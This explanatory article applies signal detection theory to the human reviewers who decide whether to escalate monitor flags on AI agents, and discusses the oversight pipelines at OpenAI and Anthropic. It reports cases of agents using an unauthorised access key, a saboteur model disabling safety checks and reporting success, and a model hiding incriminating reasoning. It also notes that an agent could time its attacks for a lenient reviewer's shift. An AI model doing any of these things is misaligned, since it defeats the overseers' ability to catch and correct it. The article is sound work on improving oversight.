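# Differences in escalation threshold among human reviewers of flagged AI behavior

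## Reviewer skill and reviewer threshold

A human reviewer's escalation threshold is the amount of evidence the reviewer requires before passing on suspicious AI behavior for investigation or action. It matters because AI companies now run agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and these work too fast for staff to check line by line. An automated monitor flags what looks wrong, and people then decide which flags to pursue. Those people differ in how well they can tell real misbehavior from harmless activity and in how much evidence they want before they act. These two differences can look alike in a record that shows only decisions, but they require different remedies.

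Suppose an agent is asked to fix a slow database query. Its own access key doesn't work, so it finishes the job with a key from another team's configuration file. A monitor flags the log. One reviewer escalates because the agent used a credential nobody had given it. Another reviewer reads the log just as carefully and notices the same key, but dismisses the flag because the agent used the key only to finish its work. Both reviewers would rate the log's suspiciousness as 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, but the first escalates at 5 and the second at 8.

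A monitor flags an agent's behavior, and a human reviewer decides whether to escalate it. This process is usually part of a control protocol, a set of procedures meant to limit the harm an AI system can do even if it is misaligned (pursues ends its developers did not intend). If the reviewer dismisses a flag, it goes no further, however good the monitor is. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists flagging a case and escalating a decision among the interventions open to a human overseer. It describes overseers as gathering evidence until they have enough to warrant stepping in, and that amount is the threshold.

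### Two curves and a cut-off

Signal detection theory is the standard mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. It assumes that each flag leaves the reviewer with an impression whose strength a single number can represent. Most harmless cases look innocent, but a few look bad, such as an odd command that somebody had in fact authorized. Real misbehavior looks worse on average, though some of it looks quite ordinary. A plot of how often each strength of impression occurs shows two bell curves, one for harmless cases and one for real misbehavior further to the right. The curves overlap where the same impression could come from either kind of case.

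The reviewer sets a cut-off somewhere along this line and escalates whatever falls to the right of it. Escalating a real case is a hit, and failing to escalate one is a miss. Escalating a harmless case is a false alarm, and not escalating one is a correct rejection. Two proportions describe all four outcomes. The hit rate H is the share of real misbehavior the reviewer escalates, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless cases the reviewer escalates. Moving the cut-off left raises both rates, and moving it right lowers both. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that a reviewer can raise the hit rate and lower the false-alarm rate together only by shrinking the overlap between real and harmless cases, which takes better evidence or more skill at judging it.

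The theory has one number for the overlap and another for the cut-off:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the center, that has that proportion of the area to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.977) is about 2. The first formula gives d', the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, which is the reviewer's skill. A d' of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell real cases from harmless ones. The second formula gives c, the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the peaks, which is negative for a reviewer who escalates readily and positive for one who wants more evidence.

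Two hypothetical reviewers, A and B, both have a d' of 2. Reviewer A sets c at −1 and escalates 97.7 percent of real misbehavior and half of all harmless cases. Reviewer B sets c at +1 and escalates half of the real misbehavior and only 2.3 percent of the harmless cases. They are equally skilled, since the formula gives 2 − 0 for A and 0 − (−2) for B. Metz (2006), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis*, describes the same difference between two equally skilled radiologists reading mammograms. The one who recommends a biopsy at the slightest sign of abnormality finds more cancers but also sends more healthy women for biopsies.

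Plotting H against F for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each level of skill has its own curve, and changing the threshold moves a reviewer along it. The rows below are five points on the curve for d' = 2.

| Threshold c | False-alarm rate F | Hit rate H | Correct decisions when half the cases are real | Correct decisions when 1 case in 100 is real |
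|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (reviewer A) | 0.50 | 0.977 | 74% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 81% | 69% |
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 84% | 84% |
| +0.5 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 81% | 93% |
| +1 (reviewer B) | 0.023 | 0.50 | 74% | 97% |

Reviewer A's point is near the top of the graph, halfway across, and reviewer B's is near the left edge, halfway up. A more skilled pair would be on a curve that bends closer to the top left corner. The area under the curve measures skill independently of threshold. For d' = 2 it is 0.92, so either reviewer, shown one real case and one harmless case side by side, would pick out the real one about 92 times in 100.

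### Why accuracy cannot separate skill from threshold

On a test set in which half the cases are real, A and B both score 74 percent. A manager who saw only the scores could not tell that one of them lets through half of all misbehavior and the other almost none. A third reviewer with the same skill but a cut-off at the midpoint scores 84 percent and looks better than either. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* gives nearly the same example from a test of memory for faces, in which two people with a d' of 2 score 84 and 74 percent, and the lower score comes entirely from a readiness to answer "yes". A reviewer with a cut-off at the midpoint but a d' of only 1.28 also scores 74 percent, in this case because of lower skill.

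The comparison is more misleading in the last column of the table, where one case in a hundred is real. B is 97 percent accurate and A is 50 percent accurate, and almost all of the difference comes from harmless cases. Someone who dismissed every flag unread would be more accurate than either, at 99 percent. Metz made this objection to accuracy in disease screening long ago.

Other simple scores have the same problem. Stanislaw and Todorov find that the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, and the difference between them each mix skill with threshold. That difference is 0.48 for both A and B, but 0.68 for their equally skilled colleague whose threshold lies between theirs. Separating skill from threshold requires both H and F for the same person, and an organization can get those only from cases whose true answer it knows. Those cases have to include harmless ones, because a reviewer who escalates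 all 25 of 25 planted attacks may have excellent judgment or may escalate everything.

### Where the threshold should sit

Whether A or B has the better threshold depends on how common real misbehavior is among the flagged cases and how harmful each kind of error is.

Consider a single flag that makes an impression of strength x. Dismissing it carries an expected cost equal to the probability that the case is real, given x, times the cost of a miss. Escalating it carries an expected cost equal to the probability that the case is harmless, given x, times the cost of a false alarm. The reviewer should escalate when the expected cost of dismissing is the larger. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the case is real are the odds before anyone looked at it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the real-case curve at x divided by the height of the harmless-case curve at x. Putting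 these together, the reviewer should escalate when the likelihood ratio exceeds

β = (harmless cases / real cases) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

It remains to turn β into a position for the cut-off. Measure x from the midpoint, so that the harmless curve peaks at −d'/2 and the real curve at +d'/2. The heights of the curves at x are then proportional to exp[−(x + d'/2)²/2] and exp[−(x − d'/2)²/2]. Divide the real-case height by the harmless-case height, take the natural logarithm, and the squared terms cancel, which leaves d' times x. The condition for escalating becomes d'x > ln(β), and the best threshold is

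c* = ln(β) / d'

Stanislaw and Todorov's example, with a d' of 2 and a cut-off half a standard deviation below the midpoint, provides a check. The heights of the two curves at the cut-off are 0.1295 and 0.3521, which gives a ratio of 0.37. The natural logarithm of that ratio is −1, which equals the d' of 2 times the cut-off's position of −0.5.

If there are 99 harmless flags for every real one and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, β is 1 and the best threshold is the midpoint, which neither reviewer uses. With the same mix of flags, reviewer A's threshold is best only if a miss is about 730 times as bad as a false alarm, and reviewer B's only if it is about 13 times as bad. So two equally skilled people doing the same job are acting as though their views of how bad a miss is, relative to a false alarm, differed by a factor of about 55.

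A and B may not hold such different views. Their behavior reveals only β, which is the product of the odds they put against a case being real and the relative costs they assign to false alarms and misses. B may consider a miss as bad as A does but believe that real cases are much rarer. If so, telling both reviewers the actual rate would bring them closer, whereas a dispute about costs needs somebody with the authority to settle it. Metz thought such disputes were hard to settle in medicine, where comparing diagnostic tests at the operating point with the best expected outcome is sound in theory but rarely done, because people cannot agree on the relative costs and benefits.

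Skill is in the denominator of the formula, so two reviewers who agree on the odds and on how bad each kind of error is should still set different cut-offs if one is more skilled. With ln(β) equal to 1, the best c is 0.5 for a reviewer with a d' of 2 and 1.0 for a reviewer with a d' of 1. The less skilled reviewer has poorer evidence and should rely more on the background odds. Strictly speaking, then, a team should share β, and sharing c is equivalent only when reviewers have similar skill or β is 1.

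The odds in β are the odds among the flags a reviewer sees, so they depend on the monitor. If the monitor starts flagging more freely, a larger share of the flagged cases will usually be harmless. The reviewers' best threshold then rises, even though the agents have not changed.

### When the curves are not equally wide

These formulas assume that both curves are normal (the standard bell shape) and have the same standard deviation. The normality assumption is less restrictive than it looks. Metz notes that an ROC curve depends only on the order in which the evidence ranks the cases, so it is enough that some stretching of the scale would make both curves roughly normal. The assumption of equal standard deviations is more doubtful. Stanislaw and Todorov single it out as suspect and add that it can't be tested with yes-or-no decisions. Testing it requires people to grade their suspicion on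 a scale.

With agent misbehavior there is some reason to expect unequal widths, since real cases might range from open sabotage to one odd line in a long log. That is a guess and shouldn't be relied on, but an example shows how unequal widths would affect d'. If the peaks stay 2 units apart and the two cut-offs stay where they were, but the real cases spread one and a half times as widely as the harmless ones, Reviewer B's rates stay the same and the formula still gives B a d' of 2. Reviewer A's hit rate drops to 0.91, and the formula gives A a d' of 1.33. The two reviewers are still on one ROC curve and equally able, but B, the stricter one, now appears to be 50% more skilled.

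The measure d_a still works in this case. It divides the distance between the peaks by a kind of average of the two standard deviations, and gives 1.57 for both A and B. The area under the whole ROC curve also works, and requires fewer assumptions. The shortcut c* = ln(β)/d' fails because the likelihood ratio no longer rises evenly with the evidence, but the rule behind it still holds. The best operating point is where the slope of the ROC curve equals β, and an analyst can look for that point on a measured curve.

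### From radar to the oversight of AI

The ROC curve's name comes from Second World War radar, whose operators had to decide whether a blip was a German bomber, a friendly plane or noise, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Saving Women's Lives* (2005). In the 1950s, Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of ideal detectors at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group, and Spike Tanner, John Swets and David Green applied it to psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli produce sensations, according to Acoustics Today (2021).

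In a 1949 presidential address to the Radiological Society of North America, L. H. Garland observed that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the profession found this disturbing and mysterious until it learned that differences in response bias were partly responsible. Radiologists were then told to read all the images with a low cut-off and reread the positive ones with a high cut-off.

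In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose treating human oversight of AI in the same terms. Laws and ethical guidelines call for effective oversight, which they argue depends on people reliably detecting a system's errors. They divide this ability into sensitivity, which is how well people can detect errors, and response bias, which is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. Features of the task, the system and the person may affect either one.

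They apply the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but run into a difficulty with unfairness. Hits and false alarms depend on what counts as an error, and for unfairness somebody has to choose that standard. Flagged agent behavior raises the same difficulty, as in the case of the borrowed access key. If one reviewer thinks that using another team's key is misbehavior in itself, and the other thinks it is misbehavior only when the agent does harm with it, they disagree about which curve the case belongs to. In the record this would look just like a difference in threshold, but adjusting the cut-offs would not resolve it.

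Experiments that apply this idea have studied tasks similar to flag review, but not flag review itself. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor d' differed detectably between the groups. But compared with people working alone, c was 0.19 lower among those who received a bare recommendation and 0.34 lower among those who received a recommendation with an explanation. Accuracy scores alone would not have revealed this difference. Task knowledge predicted d' but had no detectable effect on c, so Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift in c as novices. The study provides limited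 support for that conclusion, because its participants were lay people who did only 20 puzzles each.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) test AI models as overseers and point out that a judge that rejects more work may only be more suspicious. In the most susceptible of their five models, the false alarm rate on correct work rose from 58 to 96 percent as the accompanying account of the work grew more detailed, while the pooled hit rate across all five stayed above 99 percent. They interpret this as a shift in threshold, which is plausible. However, d' is hard to measure when hit rates are that close to 100 percent, because very different levels of skill produce nearly the same hit rate.

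Schlicker and Langer, who co-wrote the proposal, have also tested oversight on medical staff. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, including final-year medical students, to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI whose reliability fell from 90 percent to zero over four blocks. Correct classifications fell from 81 to 58 percent, and only 12.5 percent of the participants said unprompted that they had noticed the system getting worse. The published results include accuracy but not d' or c. The bad advice may have made it harder for participants to tell normal from abnormal heart sounds, or made them more inclined to give one of the two answers. Separate hit and false-alarm rates for each block would help distinguish these explanations.

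## Human review of flagged AI agents

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed more about their monitors than about the people who review what the monitors flag. Their figures for human review are mostly volumes and deadlines, which don't give a hit rate or a false-alarm rate.

### What the companies have disclosed

In March 2026 OpenAI reported about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of trajectories, or fewer than one per 10,000. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's work on a task, including its commands and, where available, its written reasoning. The number of alerts depends on the agents' behavior and the monitor's settings, not on whether reviewers dismissed or escalated the alerts.

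OpenAI has since rebuilt the system. In August it slowed the training of its newest models, partly because one of them, Astra, showed signs of critical-level skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring that the company now requires. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning for problems such as data theft or unauthorized access. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false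 positive. By late October, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the human response came after four automated layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

The pause rule amounts to a written escalation threshold, and a low one, since any remaining doubt leads to a pause. Engineers can still apply it differently, because it doesn't say how certain "conclusively" is. If one engineer takes it to mean 99 percent sure that the flag is false and another takes it to mean 90 percent, the first pauses the activity when the odds that the case is real exceed 1 to 99, and the second when they exceed 1 to 9, which is 11 times higher. If both have a d' of 2 and agree on how common real cases are, their thresholds will be about 1.2 apart (the natural logarithm of 11, divided by 2), more than half the distance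 between reviewers A and B in the earlier example.

Because of the deadline, a slow reader who hasn't finished the log after 30 minutes has to pause the activity, while a faster colleague with the same standard of proof may already have cleared it. The slow reader would then appear to have a lower threshold in a record of decisions. The rule also gives the decision to several teams, and OpenAI did not specify in August how they settle a disagreement. The group's threshold is the lowest among the teams if any one of them can insist on a pause, and the highest if they all have to agree to it.

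OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model's September release, confirms that monitoring covers all of the company's internal work in which Astra models use tools, and that it pages people who can stop that work. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Better behavior would produce that result, and OpenAI's other alignment tests also suggest that Astra behaves better. But OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which would also reduce the number of flags, so the count alone is not a reliable measure of behavior. Leaving out such information would probably also make real cases harder for reviewers to tell from harmless ones, lowering every reviewer's d'.

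Anthropic mainly monitors its internal agents offline, meaning that a monitor reads the record after the agent has acted. The best available figure for human review is secondhand and comes from ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's report. According to the post, a second automated stage filters out false positives and leaves about 50 trajectories a week, which AI control researchers then read by hand. The monitors check all traffic of some kinds and sample others, at rates as low as one in 5,000. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports an expansion of offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Wider coverage normally produces more flags, so the filter will have to discard more of them unless the company adds reviewers.

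Fifty trajectories a week is a manageable load, but too few to measure any reviewer's hit rate from ordinary work. If five researchers shared the reading equally and one flagged case in a hundred were real, each would see about 520 cases a year, about five of them real. A reviewer who escalates only half of all real misbehavior would still catch at least four of those five in about one year out of five. Measuring the hit rate also requires someone to find out later which dismissed cases were real, which may never happen if the sabotage succeeds.

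An automated filter changes reviewers' measured rates even when their judgment stays the same. Reviewers A and B, for example, both have a d' of 2. If a filter removes the more innocent-looking half of the harmless flags, along with the few real cases that look just as innocent, it removes exactly the flags that A used to dismiss. A now escalates everything that arrives, so A's hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100 percent, and A seems unable to tell real cases from harmless ones. B's false-alarm rate doubles to 4.6 percent and B's hit rate rises slightly to 51 percent, which gives a d' of about 1.7. The example is extreme because it assumes that the filter and the reviewers would rank the flags identically, but any filter that does part of the reviewers' work will have some effect of this kind. Rates measured behind different companies' filters therefore can't be compared directly.

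OpenAI also monitors agents run by outside developers, and it tells them in *Misalignment monitoring* that a flag means an agent's actions need review. A flag doesn't establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent went against its instructions, and OpenAI warns that monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. When the system stops a customer's agent, OpenAI tells developers to have the user or operator responsible for the task compare what the agent did with the work they intended. The alert gives that person at most a category of concern, without a transcript, so the evidence depends on what records the customer has kept. Two customers could handle the same kind of flag differently because one kept better logs, and OpenAI would have no obvious way to tell this from a difference in threshold.

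### The share of synthetic attacks that reviewers escalate

Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the kind of harm that a misaligned agent might do. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organization GovAI, finds that the companies have not published enough about these tests for outsiders to judge how well the monitoring works overall. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything on its offline monitoring. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of the flagged transcripts pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor catches everything that employees had flagged independently. GovAI considers that weak evidence, because employees may notice only the obvious cases.

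GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It also asks for the time between an attack and its detection. Multiplying the three shares gives the overall share of attacks caught. If a company monitors half of its outputs, sends 80 percent of the attacks in them to human review, and has reviewers who escalate 74 percent of those, it catches about 30 percent of attacks. It would catch 39 percent if reviewer A handled every case and 20 percent if reviewer B did. Because the choice of reviewer can roughly halve the share of attacks caught, GovAI is right to ask companies to publish the escalation rate.

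The number it proposes is a hit rate, which depends on reviewers' threshold as well as their skill. A company would get a share of 74 percent from reviewers with a d' of 1 who escalate 36 percent of harmless flags, reviewers with a d' of 2 who escalate 9 percent, or reviewers with a d' of 3 who escalate fewer than 1 percent. A company could also raise its published share just by telling staff to escalate more.

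A single figure for a whole team also hides differences between its reviewers. If A and B divide the synthetic attacks equally, they will together escalate 74 percent, and so will two colleagues who each escalate 74 percent. To tell these teams apart, a company would need both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate for each reviewer. It need not name the reviewers when it publishes the results. Even the range of each rate across reviewers would give outsiders much more information than a pooled hit rate.

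GovAI adds the condition that synthetic attacks should resemble the attacks a real misaligned model would make. This matters even more for estimating thresholds than for the overall estimate. Suppose that real attacks look 2 standard deviations more suspicious than harmless flags, as in the earlier example, but the synthetic ones are more blatant and look 4 standard deviations more suspicious. With the same cut-offs as before, A escalates practically all of the synthetic attacks and B escalates 97.7 percent. In a test with 25 synthetic attacks, B would get a perfect score more often than not, and the two reviewers would then look equally reliable even though B would miss half of the real attacks.

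The evaluations in OpenAI's October account include tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits of current internal traffic. The recorded incidents are real, but somebody had to notice them, so they probably tend to be conspicuous cases, for which a reviewer's threshold makes little difference. Audits of ordinary traffic could correct for this if the auditors reread flags that reviewers had dismissed, though the auditors would have their own thresholds.

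### When people label the same transcript differently

Some evidence on how much people differ comes from research in which they label agents' transcripts, usually to check an automated classifier. In *Four Bridges*, three annotators matched the classifier on 75 to 96 percent of 24 runs. The annotator who agreed with it least differed from it on six runs and the one who agreed most differed on one, so those two differed from each other on five to seven runs. That is a lot of disagreement for 24 runs, but the sample is too small to rule out chance as the reason one annotator matched the classifier so much better than the other.

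The percentages also don't distinguish strict annotators from lenient ones. An annotator with six mismatches may have been stricter than the classifier six times, more lenient six times, or a mixture. This direction is needed to identify a difference in threshold. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 flagged transcripts and agree on 88. Their agreement rate is 88 percent however the other 12 divide. If the first reviewer escalated all 12 and the second dismissed them, the first needs less to escalate. If the 12 split six and six, both escalate equally often, and a simple difference in threshold can't explain the disagreement.

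A one-sided split still doesn't prove that the thresholds differ. In audits of overeagerness, an agent's tendency to do more than it was asked, a human auditor applied an unstated rule that trivial edits don't count. Compared with a colleague who counted every unrequested edit, this auditor would dismiss more cases and never escalate one that the colleague had dismissed. That would look like a higher threshold in the record, but the two disagree about what counts as overeagerness, much as in the case of the borrowed access key.

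Other disagreements are about the facts. Anthropic's August risk report, as ai.rud.is summarizes it, describes an agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because its monitoring did not cover the agents involved and left no record to check. Two reviewers who share a definition and a threshold could still disagree about whether the deletion was a mistake. A fuller log might settle the disagreement, but telling the reviewers to be stricter would only change how they respond to the uncertainty.

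Even a complete log may leave an agent's purpose unclear. OpenAI's published examples from March include an agent that received the question "What is the time" hundreds of times, apparently from an automated loop. It eventually began ordering its user to delete a folder of access keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to manipulate the user. Some readers of the same text thought instead that the agent was trying to make the questions stop. An OpenAI researcher replied that deleting the folder would have been unlikely to end the loop.

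Two reviewers have different escalation thresholds if they agree about what the agent did, use the same definition of misbehavior, think it equally likely that the case meets that definition, and still make different decisions. Companies could find out how often this happens by having reviewers record, along with each decision, what the agent did, whether that would count as misbehavior under the written policy, and how probable it is, from 0 to 100, that the case is real misbehavior. Disagreements about definition should then cluster in one type of case, such as small edits, and appear even when both reviewers are certain of the facts. Disagreements about threshold should appear across many types of case, mostly when reviewers give middling probabilities.

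Reviewers may adjust the probability to fit a decision they have already made. A reviewer who wants to dismiss a case will be inclined to write 20 rather than 50. Asking for the probability before the decision would help somewhat. *Four Bridges* and the overeagerness audits can at most show that people who label agent transcripts disagree by amounts large enough to matter. They can't show how much of the disagreement comes from differences in threshold, and their annotators were labeling for research, where a mistaken label doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

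### An audit that relied on one reader

Anthropic has tested human judgment on a related task, deciding whether a whole model was a saboteur. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had internal knowledge of Anthropic. They trained three copies to sabotage the company's work, two on examples generated with instructions to be subtle and one on examples generated with instructions to do as much damage as possible. They used two harmless models for comparison. The saboteurs were overt, meaning the researchers did not train them to hide from an audit.

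An automated auditing agent ran about 700 test scenarios, producing about 2,100 transcripts. It scored each transcript for various kinds of bad behavior and wrote a summary report on each model. Samuel Bowman, a co-author who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours, or less than four seconds per transcript, to work out which models were saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each harmless model.

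Working alone, the auditing agent exposed only the saboteur trained to do maximum damage. It almost always scored and summarized individual acts of sabotage correctly, but lost them when it combined thousands of transcripts into averages and a report. If 5 transcripts out of 400 score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.1, and all five models in the test behaved erratically enough to hide a change of that size. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Scores for unprompted bizarre behavior were especially useful for choosing what to read.

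Bowman's threshold probably mattered little for the saboteurs, because anyone who arrived at the same probabilities would have sorted the five models correctly with any cut-off between 50 and 97 percent. Some of the evidence would also have convinced almost any reader, such as one model's statement in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Other evidence was more ambiguous. Another saboteur, asked to repair a safety service that kept crashing, disabled the service's checks instead of fixing the memory fault, and reported success. A lenient reviewer who saw only that transcript might have attributed it to careless work.

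The harmless models were harder to judge. One of them, while acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. Bowman looked for other clear examples of sabotage but could not substantiate any, and left the model below 50 percent. A reviewer who considered one clear deception sufficient would have called that model a saboteur, and would have ended up with three hits and one false alarm in two harmless models. Treutlein and colleagues note that a real audit would have followed up on such red flags. They add that the harmless models misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic had released, and that the automated agent would have succeeded without help against the released version of Sonnet 4.5.

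Bowman's request for a second example was reasonable, because someone who reads many transcripts from one model has many chances to be misled. If 1 in 100 transcripts from a harmless model looks like sabotage to a particular reader, and that reader examines 100 of them, the chance of seeing at least one is 63 percent. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 10 percent. A reader who condemns a model over a single transcript therefore needs stronger evidence from that transcript the more transcripts they read. Reviewers also set a threshold when they decide how far down the list of scores to go and how many bad examples are enough, but these decisions never appear in the final verdict.

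The audit is encouraging evidence of skill, but it covered only five models. Someone who ranked them at random would put the three saboteurs at the top one time in ten, although Bowman also found incriminating transcripts, which a lucky guesser would not have. The evidence on false alarms is weaker, because an auditor who wrongly condemns half of all harmless models would still clear both harmless models in this audit a quarter of the time. It is also impossible to tell from one auditor how much another qualified person's verdicts would differ. Anthropic could find out fairly easily by giving the same transcripts to several of its researchers and comparing both their verdicts and their estimates of the probability that each model is a saboteur.

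Thresholds would matter much more if the saboteur were less obvious. Treutlein and colleagues expect the hardest case to be a model that only underperforms, in ways that look like honest mistakes. No single transcript would be damning, and an auditor might have to compare average performance across many tasks. Auditors' estimates of the probability of sabotage would more often fall in the middle of the scale, where one qualified auditor would block a model's release and another would allow it.

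## What unequal thresholds do to a control protocol: a worked example

Reviewers A and B, the hypothetical colleagues who each have a d' of 2, share a queue of 1,000 flags, of which 50 are real misbehavior and 950 are harmless. The results below are illustrative and follow from the equal-width bell curves of the earlier example.

| Who reviews the flags | Real cases escalated (of 50) | Harmless cases escalated (of 950) |
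|---|---|---|
| A alone | 49 | 475 |
| B alone | 25 | 22 |
| A and B, with each flag going to one of them at random | 37 | 248 |
| Two reviewers with a d' of 2 who both set c at 0 | 42 | 151 |

The teams in the last two rows have the same skill and average threshold, but the team whose two reviewers share a threshold catches five more real cases and sends investigators nearly 100 fewer harmless ones.

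The loss comes from the flags near each reviewer's cut-off. Before review, the odds that a flag is real are 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio at a cut-off c is exp(d'c), which is about 7.4 for B and 1/7.4 for A. B therefore dismisses some flags that have nearly a 28 percent chance of being real, while A escalates some with a chance just over 0.7 percent. If the team dropped some of A's weakest escalations and escalated the same number of B's strongest dismissals instead, it would catch more misbehavior with the same number of escalations.

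The ROC curve on the graph is concave, rising steeply at first and then flattening, so a straight line between two points on it runs below the curve. When two reviewers with different thresholds split the flags evenly at random, the team's point is halfway along the line between theirs, at a false-alarm rate of 0.26 and a hit rate of 0.74. Two reviewers with a shared threshold could catch 46 real cases instead of 37 with the same number of false escalations, or catch the same 37 with only 82 false escalations.

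### How pooled records understate skill

An analyst who had only the team's totals would calculate a d' of 1.28 for the mixed team, although each member has a d' of 2. The gap comes from the difference between A's and B's thresholds, so the obvious response, training them to read logs better, wouldn't fix it.

The size of the error follows a simple rule when thresholds vary across a large team in a bell curve with standard deviation s. A reviewer escalates when the impression minus the cut-off is above zero. For a randomly assigned flag, that difference varies because impressions vary (variance 1) and because cut-offs do (variance s²), so its standard deviation is √(1 + s²). The distance between the peaks stays the same, which gives

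pooled d' = d' / √(1 + s²)

With a d' of 2, a spread of 0.5 gives a pooled d' of 1.79, and a spread of 1 gives 1.41. Thresholds of −1 and +1 also have a standard deviation of 1, but the exact result for A and B is lower, at 1.28, because two people at opposite extremes don't form a bell curve. Small differences in threshold lower the pooled d' only slightly. Halving the spread from 1 to 0.5 recovers almost two thirds of the lost d', so a team gets most of the benefit without exact agreement. A single reviewer whose threshold varies from flag to flag also appears less skilled, as *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* (Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues, 2025) confirmed by simulation.

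Medical researchers often make this mistake when they compare doctors with AI. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, cite a review in which at least 70 percent of such publications averaged the doctors' sensitivity, specificity or related scores separately. They reanalyzed several well-known comparisons by fitting one summary ROC curve to the doctors in each. In a study of 22 dermatologists deciding which skin lesions needed a biopsy, the average point fell below the summary curve, and only about four of the dermatologists did worse than that average. The area under the dermatologists' curve was 0.97, against 0.94 for the AI model that they had appeared to trail. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read most of their data off published graphs by eye, and the area depends partly on parts of the curve where few doctors operate, so the 0.97 is less certain than the finding that averaging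 understated the dermatologists' performance.

Although the pooled point misrepresents the reviewers' skill, it still matters for a control protocol because it correctly gives the share of misbehavior they catch if flags reach them at random. A point on the summary curve would instead describe a team that had already agreed on a threshold.

### What an average hides from a safety estimate

A safety estimate that uses the mixed team's average hit rate of 74 percent overstates the hit rate by 24 points for any case that goes to B.

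Real reviewers can differ this much. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. On average, they wrongly called 36 percent of the healthy women's mammograms positive, but individual rates ranged from 15 to 66 percent. Each radiologist read about 170 healthy cases, so the standard error of an individual rate is about 4 percentage points, and chance can't explain that range. Sensitivity averaged 84 percent and ranged from 63 to 97 percent, but each radiologist read only about 30 cancers, so chance may explain much of that variation.

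The average is also wrong if real cases don't reach reviewers at random. Suppose B covers flags from cloud infrastructure, and 80 percent of the real misbehavior happens there. The team then catches 60 percent of all real misbehavior, but a test that split seeded cases (known-answer cases placed among the ordinary flags) evenly between A and B would have predicted 74 percent. Shifts could have the same effect if B works nights, and a misaligned agent that could tell who was on duty would do best to wait for B's shift.

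Assignment matters even more when an agent makes several attempts. Suppose it tries sabotage three times, a monitor flags every attempt, and reviewers' impressions of the three logs are independent. If each flag goes to A or B at random, the chance that the team dismisses all three is 1.8 percent. A company might prefer to give all of one agent's flags to the same person, who would get to know the context. That raises the chance to 6.3 percent, nearly all of it from cases where that person is B. If both reviewers set c at 0, the chance is 0.4 percent under either arrangement. Knowing the context could raise a reviewer's d' enough to justify the practice, but the company should include the extra risk in its estimate.

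Testing only a few reviewers can also make the estimated hit rate look more certain than it is. Suppose a company has a large staff, half like A and half like B, and gives 100 seeded attacks to each of four reviewers picked at random. If it treats the 400 decisions as one sample, it will calculate a standard error of about 2 percentage points. As an estimate of the whole staff's hit rate, the result has a true standard error of about 12 points, because it depends heavily on which four reviewers were picked. The company has a 5 in 16 chance of picking at least three reviewers like A, in which case it will report a hit rate of about 86 percent or more.

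Oakden-Rayner and Palmer point out that researchers who average sensitivity and specificity separately almost always calculate their margins of error from the number of cases and ignore the number of readers. One study had reported that CheXNet, an AI model, detected pneumonia significantly better than four radiologists. When Oakden-Rayner and Palmer allowed for differences between readers, the 95 percent interval for the radiologists' area under the curve ran from 0.66 to 0.83, which includes the model's 0.77.

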